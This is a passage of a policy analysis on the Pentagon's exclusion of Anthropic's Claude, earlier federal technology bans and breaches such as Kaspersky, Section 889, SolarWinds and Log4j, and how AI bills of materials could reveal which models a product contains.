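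The two courts also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's inability to change a deployed model. Lin concluded that the Pentagon could test a version and then rely on it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Any newer version would have whatever restrictions Anthropic had trained into it. Both points are fair, since testing can find a refusal if somebody thinks to try the right request, but a military that replaces its models every few months has to keep testing and can miss something each time.

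Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

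Henderson's worry is well founded. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could apply to all of them, and a buyer would learn little about any one supplier from the label. The law still requires the Pentagon to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, but the majority required little evidence of this. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor. The Pentagon could therefore order the removal without first knowing where Claude was being used, and contractors then had to do much the same inquiry themselves.

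The government had a better argument for doing more than ending its own purchases from Anthropic. If the Pentagon only cancelled its contracts, it could still receive Claude through Palantir or another company. Lin replied that the ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. However, the rule she cited applies only above $45,000 and exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which could include a standard Claude subscription. A contract term forbidding Claude in the delivered product would cover those cases without calling Anthropic a security risk.

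### What the Pentagon excluded

Hegseth's letter referred to the use of products or services from Anthropic and its affiliates in the Pentagon's "covered systems". It therefore excludes products by company name, and only from those systems. The letter did not distinguish between versions of Claude, so the exclusion covers both the commercial version and Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, although their safeguards differ. The commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Claude Gov has fewer safeguards, and they cannot block a request while it is running.

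The ban's scope varied depending on who described it. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the lawyers told Lin that the designation under section 3252 would apply only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. They said contractors could keep using Claude in other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon might forbid that use by other means.

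Read literally, the condition about formal subcontractors would exempt many embedded models. If an integrator reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, its contract is with Amazon, and Anthropic may not be a subcontractor. The 2018 Act is stricter. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that the Act bars Anthropic's products from Pentagon work on covered systems, and Mayer Brown describes the matching contract clauses as restricting the product's use in performing a contract.

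The table compares these versions with the Air Force laboratory's notice to its contractors. The entries are judgements where the wording is unclear.

| A contractor's use of Claude | Hegseth's post | Section 3252, as government lawyers described it | 2018 Act | Air Force laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a product for a covered Pentagon system | Barred | Barred if Anthropic is a formal subcontractor | Barred | Barred |
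| To write code for such a system | Barred | Allowed | Probably barred | Barred |
| Only in work for civilian customers | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

The same programmer could therefore be allowed to use Claude under one designation but breach a contract by using it under the other. Lin's ruling set aside the narrower designation, which removed some of this confusion, but the broader one is still in force.

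### Did the Pentagon finish?

The Pentagon says it has largely finished removing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that officials were close to moving all classified AI work to other models. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean journalist Jeong (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, repeats this report and attributes the delay beyond August to Claude's presence in several systems. The Pentagon has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead.

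A week later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon, "It's already been replaced," and added that the change had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is in a good position to know what Maven runs on, but he has an interest in telling a major customer that the change went smoothly. If he is right, the estimate of 12 to 18 months was too pessimistic. Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, so the Pentagon may have approved the new models more quickly than usual. Users could also have lost features that Sankar did not consider operational.

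The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, may be an exception. Lin's order cites news reports that the agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. Anthropic had offered Mythos to government partners for defensive cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the agency stopped using it by October or whether the Pentagon did not count that use in its statements.

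Agencies outside defence could still buy Claude. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the $1 offer would continue until October 31. A software company could therefore be removing Claude from its product for the Air Force while a civilian agency bought Claude from GSA's reseller.

The reports of success cover systems that the Pentagon runs or knows well, and provide much less evidence about suppliers' products. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many contractors reported Claude, how many products they changed or how many of their statements anyone checked. If a small vendor's document-search tool sent a request to Claude, neither the BBC's report nor Sankar's remark would reveal it.

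Some contractors may have removed more than they had to. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products completely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company can more easily show that it has no Claude anywhere than that it never uses Claude on defence work. If many companies follow this advice, the ban will have much of the effect that Hegseth demanded in February and that his lawyers could not defend in court.

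Those companies may have removed Claude unnecessarily. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

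The Pentagon could have searched for Claude more effectively by using records from the companies that host it. A cloud company knows which of its accounts send requests to Claude, because it charges for them. These records would not show which contract a request was for, and customers would object to a host handing over their records without a legal basis. But the Pentagon could have required contractors to obtain usage reports from their hosts and to ask their software suppliers to do the same. These reports would have exposed any supplier that signed a statement of "verified absence" while still paying for Claude. They would help far less with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's or Qwen, which a supplier can run on its own machines.

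## What earlier hardware and software bans and breaches showed

Federal agencies tried to keep particular companies' technology out of other companies' products years before they tried it with Claude and DeepSeek. They began removing Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017 and stopped buying some Chinese cameras and telecoms equipment in 2019. They also faced emergencies caused by software that nobody had thought to ban, SolarWinds in 2020 and Log4j in 2021. These cases show what happens when officials search catalogues for a name, rely on sellers' declarations or trust an approved vendor.

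### Section 889 and the part numbers that changed

Section 889 of the 2019 defence law names five Chinese companies. Huawei and ZTE make telecoms equipment, Hytera makes radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make cameras. Since August 13, 2019, agencies may not buy the covered equipment, or a system that has it as a "substantial or essential component". Since August 13, 2020, they also may not contract with a company that uses it, even if the use is unrelated to government work. A consultancy with Hikvision cameras in its car park could therefore lose a contract to write reports. Hegseth tried to impose roughly the same restriction on Claude with a social media post. Under Section 889, a main contractor must pass the ban on supplying the equipment down to its subcontractors, but not the ban on using it.

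Hikvision and Dahua also made cameras that other companies sold under their own brands. Section 889 covers these cameras because it applies to whatever the five companies produce, but an official who searches a catalogue for "Hikvision" won't find them.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023) examined how well GSA had kept banned equipment off the schedule, which offers nearly 64 million products and services. GSA relied mainly on contractors' declarations in SAM.gov about whether they provided or used banned equipment, and on a process called Robomod, which searched GSA's online catalogue for keywords about every three months. In nine rounds between November 2018 and February 2022, Robomod flagged 2,787 items. GSA's specialists judged 32 of them prohibited, under 23 contracts. All 23 contractors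 had declared that they did not provide or use such items.

The auditors checked the declarations of contractors that GSA had already caught, and none of those declarations had given any warning. Because the contractors were chosen this way, the finding doesn't mean that most declarations were false. Some of the contractors may have lied, but carelessness is at least as likely. One reseller that carried many manufacturers' goods offered 21 types of banned antivirus software.

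The auditors then searched the catalogue for the 32 items again and found 10 back on sale under slightly different part numbers. GSA's catalogue assigns a product a new internal number whenever the seller changes the maker's name, the part number or the unit of sale, and Robomod used the internal numbers to recognise items it had already blocked. A wireless security gateway listed as USG40W came back as USG40WNB, and Robomod missed it. GSA could not tell whether the sellers had changed the numbers on purpose. The auditors also searched with the same keywords as Robomod and found a video decoder with Dahua's name in its description and an adapter with ZTE's. GSA later said that only one of the two was prohibited.

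Another gap was that GSA did not begin looking for subsidiaries' products until February 2022, two and a half years after the ban took effect, although the law had covered them from the start. By then it knew of more than 400 subsidiaries and affiliates. One subsidiary had made about $87,000 in schedule sales in fiscal year 2020. The auditors also looked at three contracts used to sell equipment from a Dahua subsidiary, because a news report had said the company was supplying federal agencies. The description fits Lorex, a camera brand that Dahua owned at the time.

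Even after GSA had found a banned item, removing it could take months. GSA hid one item from its online catalogue on February 4, 2022, but did not change the contract until May 19. In another case, the contractor took 140 days to update its price list instead of the 30 allowed. Until a price list was updated, agencies could still order banned items directly from it. Auditors found banned items on the price lists of four of the 34 contracts they sampled, or 12%. They chose the sample deliberately, not at random, so that rate can't be applied to the whole schedule.

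GSA also did not track which agencies had bought the 32 items, so it could not readily warn them. It would have the same problem if it learned next year that CaseReader contained a banned model.

GSA accepted the auditors' recommendations, but in a later pricing audit, the GSA Office of Inspector General still urged GSA to make sure that identical products carry identical part numbers. *Multiple Award Schedule Key Areas Impacting Compliance* (2026), from the Coalition for Government Procurement, which represents contractors, asks GSA to explain how it judges whether they comply with Section 889.

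### Kaspersky's code in other companies' firewalls

In September 2017 a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive gave federal civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 90 days to start removing them. Kaspersky is based in Moscow, and DHS worried that the Russian government could use its software to get into federal networks. The directive covered only Kaspersky-branded products and expressly excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

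An agency could search its computers for Kaspersky's name, which made the directive much easier to obey. But Kaspersky also licensed its virus-scanning engine to other security companies, which built it into their own products. An antivirus engine needs regular updates to recognise new viruses, so a licensed copy could still depend on Kaspersky long after the sale. In that respect it was riskier than a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights, which needs nothing further from DeepSeek.

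Within months, Congress extended the Kaspersky ban to embedded code. From October 1, 2018, the 2018 defence law prohibited agencies from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". Agencies could therefore no longer identify banned products by brand alone. DHS's later DeepSeek order covered embedded code from the start.

In the GSA audit, eight of the ten items that had come back under new part numbers had originally been listed under numbers beginning with "USG". The auditors do not name the maker, but the numbers match firewalls from Zyxel, a Taiwanese company that had licensed Kaspersky's antivirus engine. GSA eventually concluded that only two of the ten items still included prohibited software. If Zyxel had switched to another company's engine, a block based on old part numbers would have kept out firewalls that were no longer prohibited.

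### SolarWinds and the genuine update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that many agencies used to monitor their networks. Hackers broke into the computers that SolarWinds used to build Orion from its source code, and added a back door during the build. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

SolarWinds then signed the altered update without noticing the change. A digital signature lets a customer's computer confirm that a file came from the company that holds the signing key and that nobody has changed it since the company signed it. Both were true of the Orion update, so customers' computers accepted it. SolarWinds began distributing the back door in March 2020, and the security firm FireEye discovered it in December while investigating a break-in at its own company. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.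 The hackers used the back door against far fewer, and in February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

No exclusion list would have stopped this attack, because SolarWinds was an American vendor in good standing and Orion was the product the agencies had ordered. A perfect record of origin would not have stopped it either, since the update did come from SolarWinds. Similarly, Larkfield's signature on a file of weights could prove that Larkfield had released the file, but not that the training data was free of tampering.

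Once FireEye had found the back door in Orion, good records helped agencies respond quickly. On December 13, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately, and it could list those versions by number. An agency that knew where it ran Orion could start disconnecting it within minutes.

### Log4j and the missing customer list

Log4j is an open-source component that records what a program is doing. Java programmers have built it into thousands of other software packages. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the volunteers who maintain it about a flaw that could easily give an attacker broad control of a computer. Somebody else made the flaw public before the volunteers had released a fix.

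The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that defenders lost time because nobody had a "customer list" for Log4j, or even a list of the products that contained it. President Biden had set up the board, a panel of government and industry experts, to investigate major cyber incidents. One cabinet department told the board that its staff had spent 33,000 hours protecting the department's own networks, or about a year's work for 16 people. That figure covers the whole response, including repairs, so the search alone took less time. The response also delayed other work, such as fixing unrelated flaws.

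Organisations coped best with the flaw in Log4j, a logging library, when they already knew where they used it and had the staff and procedures to act. Few could respond that well or that quickly. Log4j did not appear on purchase orders, because organisations had bought accounting software or a web server that happened to include it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board recommended better software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and suggested that the government explore a minimum standard of transparency for its software suppliers.

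The damage was smaller than many experts had feared. When the board reported in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It still called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. A purchasing ban would not have helped, because Log4j was a good product from a respectable source, and agencies needed to find their copies to repair them.

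### The same encryption module under another name

The US and Canadian governments have a procedure for certifying a cryptographic module (the hardware or software that encrypts a product's data) that another company wants to sell under its own name. US agencies that must encrypt sensitive information may use only modules that an accredited laboratory has tested and the two governments have validated. Data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected. NIST, which runs the programme with Canada's cyber security centre, publishes a numbered certificate for each validated module.

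Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a company that wants a certificate in its own name for somebody else's cryptographic module must apply through a laboratory, which confirms that the module is identical to the validated one. The company may change the code only as far as the new name, logo or colours require, so it can't use the same application to fix an unrelated bug.

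The application must include a letter of approval from the original maker. The letter must record who controls the code, who is responsible for updating it, and whether a third company may rebrand the module again. The laboratory also supplies a new security policy (the public document that describes the module), whose technical content must be identical to the original's. NIST then issues a certificate with a new number but the same expiry date as the original, so a company can't extend a module's approval by renaming it.

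A rebranded certificate can be hard to trace back to the original. NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-2 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2023), which covers an older version of the standard, gives an example in which Vendor A's module becomes Vendor B's. The vendor's name, product link and version numbers all change, with hardware version 3.0 becoming "AA" and firmware version 8.3 becoming "XZ". A buyer comparing the two certificates could easily think they cover different modules.

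A rebranded module keeps the earlier certificates for its individual encryption methods, which the rebrander may not alter. Each module's entry in the database behind NIST's *Validated Modules* cites these certificates, so a patient buyer can trace them back to the original maker. The link is much plainer when one validated module contains another. NIST's *Caveats* has standard wording for that case, which names the embedded module and gives its certificate number, but it has no equivalent for a rebranded module.

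Some vendors would probably dislike a clearer link between a rebranded module and the original. wolfSSL, which sells encryption software, advertises rebranding as a way to show that the module is "an integral part of your product, not just a third-party component". OpenSSL (2023) offers rebranded certificates free to customers who pay for its premium support. The laboratory and NIST know whose module a rebranded certificate covers, but an ordinary buyer has to work it out.

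GSA could borrow most of this procedure for a product that runs another developer's model unchanged. The integrator would submit Larkfield's letter and a laboratory's confirmation that the weights were Heron's, and the public entry would give Heron's number. Applying the procedure to every AI product would be slow, though. NIST listed only 771 active certificates in late November 2026, and encryption modules change far less often than AI models.

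The programme lets a vendor use a shorter process instead of completely new testing if it has changed less than 30% of a module's security features, which the laboratory measures separately for each of several categories. The Korean ministry had no such threshold when it judged Naver's encoder. A sensible threshold would be hard to choose for AI, however, because Cursor adjusted every parameter of Kimi K2.5 and probably still kept much of what Moonshot had taught it.

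### Chinese chips from December 2027

From December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence law bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from certain Chinese companies. The law names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC and lets the government add others. Most sellers have never had to trace the chips in their products. For critical systems, the ban also covers equipment that uses another product containing a banned chip. For example, an agency could be unable to buy a ground control station because the drone it controls contains a banned chip.

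In February, the FAR Council (2026), which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed how sellers should comply. Before bidding, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in what it sells to the government. It could start with manufacturers' websites or commercial tools for tracing supply chains. If these were not enough, it would have to ask its suppliers, which the FASCSA clause does not require.

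The company would then certify that it had made the inquiry and was not offering anything prohibited. If it had found a banned chip, it would have to disclose what it knew, including the manufacturer, the risks and any alternatives, so that the agency could consider an exception or a waiver. If it discovered or suspected a banned chip after winning the contract, it would have to report it within 72 hours, although Congress had allowed up to 60 days. Main contractors would have to put the same clause into every subcontract for electronic products or services.

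Two features of the proposal would make honest answers more likely. A company that reports a banned chip in someone else's product could not be held civilly liable or judged an irresponsible contractor because of the report. A company that made the product itself would get the same protection only if it could document a thorough effort to find and remove the chips. The Commerce Department may also publish a list of companies that have certified their own products as free of banned chips. Buyers could rely on the list unless they had reason to doubt an entry, so hundreds of resellers could rely on one manufacturer's inquiry.

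A similar rule for AI would reduce the incentive that a wide ban on DeepSeek gives an integrator not to ask which model a product contains. The integrator could report that CaseReader contained a banned model without being sued for it, although it might still lose the sale.

The council estimates that tracing chips will cost $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first, and expects companies to bear nearly all of the cost. Under its proposed exceptions, agencies could keep equipment they already own, and a commercial product with no alternative would be exempt until December 2028. The rule would apply to IT services but not to most commercial services, such as hotel rooms. The council did not intend to exempt small purchases or ordinary off-the-shelf products, because those contain chips too.

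### Matching a model to a list

A chip remains the same chip after delivery, an assurance that buyers of AI often lack. Its maker gives it a part number and keeps production records, and an engineer who doubts the paperwork can open the device and inspect the chip.

Engineers can identify a software file by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. After the flaw in the Log4j software component became public, agencies could search their computers for known versions of it, but they could miss copies that programmers had packed inside larger files or altered slightly.

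The hash also works for a model if somebody has the original file. Suppose Larkfield had published Heron's weights with their hash and the integrator was running them unchanged. An auditor with access to the integrator's server could confirm this in minutes. But if the integrator trained Heron further on pension law, the hash of the new weights wouldn't match any that Larkfield had published. The auditor couldn't even tell from the hashes that the two models were related, because hashes of similar files are no more alike than hashes of unrelated ones. Compressing the weights to save memory would have the same effect.

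| Item | What a buyer can check | What defeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or firewall | Brand and part number | A new brand or number, or new software inside |
| Chip | Part number and the maker's records | False markings or records |
| Software component | Version number and hash | Any alteration to the file |
| Downloaded model, unchanged | Hash of the weights | Compression or further training |
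| Retrained model | Hash of the new weights, if the seller provides it | The hash does not reveal the base model |
| Hosted model | The name that the host gives it | The host can put another model behind the name |

With a hosted model, the agency has no file to check. The host can replace the model overnight, and the agency's software will keep sending requests to the same address. SolarWinds' customers at least had the bad update on their own machines, so investigators could examine it. An agency that suspected last month's version of a hosted model would have only its own records of the model's answers, unless the host had kept the old weights and was willing to share them.

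Repairs also work differently. If Larkfield found a flaw in Heron, it could correct the version on its own computers, and every customer using that version would get the fix the same day, which was not possible with Log4j. But an integrator that had retrained a downloaded copy of Heron could not just swap in the corrected weights the way a programmer can often replace a faulty component. It would have to repeat its training on pension law and test CaseReader again, and some integrators would presumably put that off for years.

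## What an AI bill of materials records

A buyer can't recognise a retrained model from its hash, so somebody who knows the model's history has to write it down. Programmers already keep this kind of record, a software bill of materials (SBOM), for ordinary software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models, training data and outside services that an AI product uses. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of what an AIBOM should contain. But no general US rule requires sellers to provide one, and they often don't know everything that belongs in it.

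### The list of software parts

An SBOM works like the ingredients list on packaged food, except that each ingredient can have its own list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies from around the world helped to write, sets out 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, the components it depends on, and a hash with the method for calculating it. The other nine describe the list itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool. The original 2021 version had seven fields, including "supplier", which CISA has replaced with "producer" because people could not agree whether a distributor counted as a supplier.

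Companies normally generate an SBOM automatically. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, describes tools that read the package lists programmers use to build the software, tools that search the source code, and tools that examine the finished program for traces of known components.

These methods work much better for code than for models. Weights are data, and CISA lets authors omit files that aren't code, although it also counts AI systems as components. If the model runs on a host's computers, the tool may find only the small library that sends requests to it. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a product can contain OpenAI's library and send every request to Kimi.

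An SBOM can also omit the original model behind a retrained one. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to operate, and Composer 2 doesn't need Moonshot's original file to run. An SBOM for Cursor's editor could therefore meet that definition without mentioning Kimi K2.5. In a footnote, CISA recommends recording copied code as a separate version of the original, and a careful SBOM author could treat copied weights the same way. But CISA also wants only one producer listed for each component, so Composer 2's entry would name Cursor's company and not Moonshot.

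### Federal requirements since 2021

President Biden made software bills of materials (SBOMs) part of federal policy in May 2021, in an order that followed the SolarWinds attack. The White House budget office (OMB) then told agencies to collect statements from software companies about how they developed their products. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that an agency needed a company's self-attestation, on a form from CISA, before it could use certain software. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM where they thought it appropriate.

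Nobody systematically checked whether the statements were true. *Executive Order 14144* (Biden, 2025), signed four days before Biden left office, would have required companies to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would have continuously checked a sample. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results by company and software version, and could have referred failures to the Attorney General.

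President Trump deleted these provisions in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), shortly before the deadline for writing them into contracts. The customer list was a serious loss because it would have given CISA at least a rough idea of which agencies had bought a company's software. GSA lacked a similar record for banned equipment.

The self-attestation requirement ended on January 23, 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew it as "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set its own requirements. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may require a company to provide a current SBOM on request, and for a cloud service the contract should specify that the SBOM describes the software actually running.

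Vought, who directs OMB, reasonably objected to the old form. It covered a company's working practices, so an agency learned very little from a signed copy about what was in the product. But he could have required SBOMs instead. Because he made them optional, a software company can face different demands from different agencies, or none.

Some other rules are stricter. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that since March 2023 companies seeking approval for internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM. The Commerce Department considered a similar requirement for its ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, but carmakers objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, they instead certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep the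 evidence in case the department asks for it.

### Fifty fields in seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls its list "minimum elements" but states that none is mandatory. The list has 50 fields in seven clusters and supplements an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). Several of the fields could help a buyer find out whether a branded product uses another company's model.

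| Cluster | Fields | What could reveal another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (the list itself) | 10 | A relationship recording that one component is "largely derived" from another |
| System | 9 | The models in the product; the outside services that receive data |
| Models | 13 | Every company that trained the model; its lineage, identifiers, hash, size, design, tokenizer and licence |
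| Datasets | 10 | Where training data came from and, if a machine generated it, how |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system, which may point to the host |
| Security | 4 | Links to lists of known flaws, which may be on the original developer's site |
| Performance | 2 | Nothing directly |

The field for a model's producer clearly improves on the ordinary SBOM. It can contain several names, and the working group suggests including the companies involved in pretraining, later training and fine-tuning. Composer 2's entry would therefore name both Moonshot and Cursor's company.

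A single field, "model description", covers the model's lineage, abilities and limitations. An official enforcing the DeepSeek order would most want to see the lineage, but a seller could fill in the field without naming the base model. A person reading the entry might notice the omission, but a program that only checks for empty fields would not. The derivation relationship in the metadata cluster is easier for a program to read, but the word "largely" gives a seller room to argue. Cursor, for example, could have pointed out that three quarters of Composer 2's computing was its own.

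Other fields could reveal a model's origin even if the seller left out its lineage. An AIBOM should include the parameter count, which linked Rakuten's model to DeepSeek V3, and the tokenizer, which linked Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5. The dataset cluster could also reveal distillation, since a company that trained its model on Claude's answers should explain how it obtained this synthetic data, although a company that broke Anthropic's terms to get it would presumably prefer to leave that field blank.

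No field directly records the host or the country where it runs the model. A buyer would have to work these out from the description of where data goes. The group also decided against a separate field for how much an AI system can do without human approval, partly because different countries may deal with that in their safety rules.

The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that the G7 list can serve as a minimum. The list is voluntary, and the Institute considers some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. It also criticises the working group for not involving enough of the people who would have to produce and use the lists. These are fair criticisms of the G7 text as a contract requirement, but it is already useful as a checklist for an agency writing its own questions.

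### How two formats record a derived model

Computers can search thousands of AIBOMs only if sellers write them in a standard format. The two in wide use are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software and can now also describe models and datasets.

SPDX 3.0 stores the link between two models as a separate record. A record that the integrator made CaseReader's model from Heron would list CaseReader's model, the relationship "descendantOf", and Heron, in that order. The author can mark the record as complete or incomplete, or make no claim either way. Someone other than the integrator can also publish the record, so an auditor who discovered the link later could add it without editing the integrator's file.

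CycloneDX puts the link inside the entry for the newer model, which can have a "pedigree" section where the author lists the model's "ancestors", in this case Heron. A merged model would have several ancestors. This is easier to read because everything about CaseReader's model is in one place, but a buyer who receives only the integrator's file depends on the integrator having filled in that section.

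With either format, a search for Heron would find CaseReader if the integrator had recorded the link. Neither "descendantOf" nor "ancestors" shows whether the integrator fine-tuned the model, compressed it or merged it with another. The author can explain this elsewhere in free text, but an official who wanted to ban retrained versions and exempt distilled ones would have to read each explanation.

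Safronov and colleagues, who are promoting a rival scheme, are more critical of both formats. They say SPDX treats datasets as ordinary files and that neither format properly connects a model with the data and code that produced it. This is too harsh on SPDX 3.0, which has a "trainedOn" relationship for linking a model to a dataset. But they are right that a seller can name any model as an ancestor in either format without proving it.

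### The AIBOM of a coding assistant

Suppose the integrator behind CaseReader also sells a coding assistant called CodeReader to the pensions agency's programmers. Larkfield has published Heron's weights, and the integrator has retrained them on code. It pays a hosting company, Northgate, to run the retrained model. When Northgate's computers are busy, CodeReader sends requests to Osprey, a closed model that its developer, Marlow, runs on its own machines.

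In the table, a change "without notice" is one that nobody has to report to the agency unless a contract requires it.

| Field | Entry | Who knows | Can it change without notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | CodeReader 4.2 | Seller | Yes |
| Author and date of list | The seller, November 2, 2026 | Seller | No |
| Main model | CodeReader-M 1.3 | Seller | Yes |
| Base model | Heron 2, by Larkfield | Seller | Not within version 1.3 |
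| Heron's own base model | None declared | Larkfield | No |
| Heron's training data | Unknown | Larkfield | No |
| Retraining data | Licensed code; sources withheld | Seller | Not within version 1.3 |
| Hash of CodeReader-M | A 64-character code | Seller | Not within version 1.3 |
| Copy in use | Compressed to save memory | Northgate | Yes |
| Host and location | Northgate, Ohio | Northgate; the seller knows what its contract promises | Yes |
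| Fallback model | Osprey, by Marlow | Seller | Yes |
| Version of Osprey in use | "Latest" | Marlow | Yes |
| Osprey's base model and hash | Unknown | Marlow | Yes |
| When Osprey answers | After a ten-second wait | Seller | Yes |
| How long Marlow keeps requests | Up to 30 days | Marlow | Yes |

The seller can fill in about half of these entries from its own records. For the rest it has to rely on Larkfield, Northgate and Marlow, and it has no contract with Larkfield because it downloaded the weights. The entry "none declared" for Heron's base means only that Larkfield did not mention one. If Larkfield had left out a base model, as Rakuten appears to have done, the integrator would unknowingly pass on the omission.

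The table uses both "unknown" and "withheld" because CISA wants people who write ordinary SBOMs to distinguish between them. The integrator doesn't know what data Larkfield used, but it knows the sources of its own code and has chosen not to disclose them. A buyer can negotiate over withheld information, perhaps by promising to keep it confidential, but would gain nothing by pressing the integrator about Heron's training data.

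The base model is one of the more dependable entries, because the integrator downloaded Heron itself and later events can't change what CodeReader-M 1.3 was made from. An agency could therefore use AIBOMs effectively to find products containing Heron's weights, provided that the companies that retrained the model wrote them honestly. A reseller that had bought a finished model would know much less about its origins.

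The entries for Osprey are the least dependable, because Marlow can replace the model without telling the integrator. The AIBOM also can't show whether Osprey has processed a certain file, so an agency would still need the router's log.

Northgate compressed its copy of the file, so that copy no longer matches the hash. An auditor would need a second hash from Northgate and a record of how it compressed the file.

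### Getting sellers to write AIBOMs

The Institute sees two ways to make AIBOMs common. On the supply side, developers, software companies, buyers and governments would agree on a short list of fields, as they did for SBOMs. The Institute suggests starting with 21, nine of them about models. One field records lineage, and separate fields record a model's "supplier", where the seller got it, and its "origin", the organisation that created it. For CodeReader's fallback, the supplier and origin are the same company. For a copy of DeepSeek's weights on Amazon's cloud, they would be Amazon and DeepSeek, so an agency could see from the two entries that a Chinese model was running on an American host.

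On the demand side, buyers could start by using contracts to require sellers to keep an inventory of the models, data, software and services in their products and to answer questions about them. Sellers would not have to hand over the inventory. The payment card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep a similar inventory of their software. Buyers could introduce this requirement immediately, since nobody has to agree on a format first. GSA could add it to its new AI clause.

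An agreed list may go unused if no customer asks for it. If buyers set requirements without an agreed list, sellers could end up filling in a different form for each buyer, as Pentagon contractors did when they had to declare whether they used Claude. The Institute therefore wants both, with a timetable that ends in a requirement for full AIBOMs. Its model legislation would give officials 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 to put them into purchasing rules. That is about two years in total, much longer than Cursor took to go from Composer 2 to training new models from scratch.

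In June 2026 a member of Congress proposed a faster route. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would change the annual defence bill to stop the Pentagon from signing or renewing any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an AIBOM. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. Bynum's fields for models and datasets match the Institute's almost word for word, although the Institute had specifically advised against fixing fields in law because the technology changes too quickly. She also added many others, including access permissions, the history of every change, and the computers and networks behind the system. A small company that calls Osprey through an API could not supply much of this unless Marlow disclosed it first.

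TAIBOM, a scheme by Safronov and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, is designed to make the entries harder to alter. Whoever prepares a dataset, a training program or a set of weights calculates its hash and signs a statement about it. Later statements refer to earlier ones, so a buyer can follow the signatures from the running system to the training data. If someone changed the weights after the statement was signed, their hash would no longer match the original.

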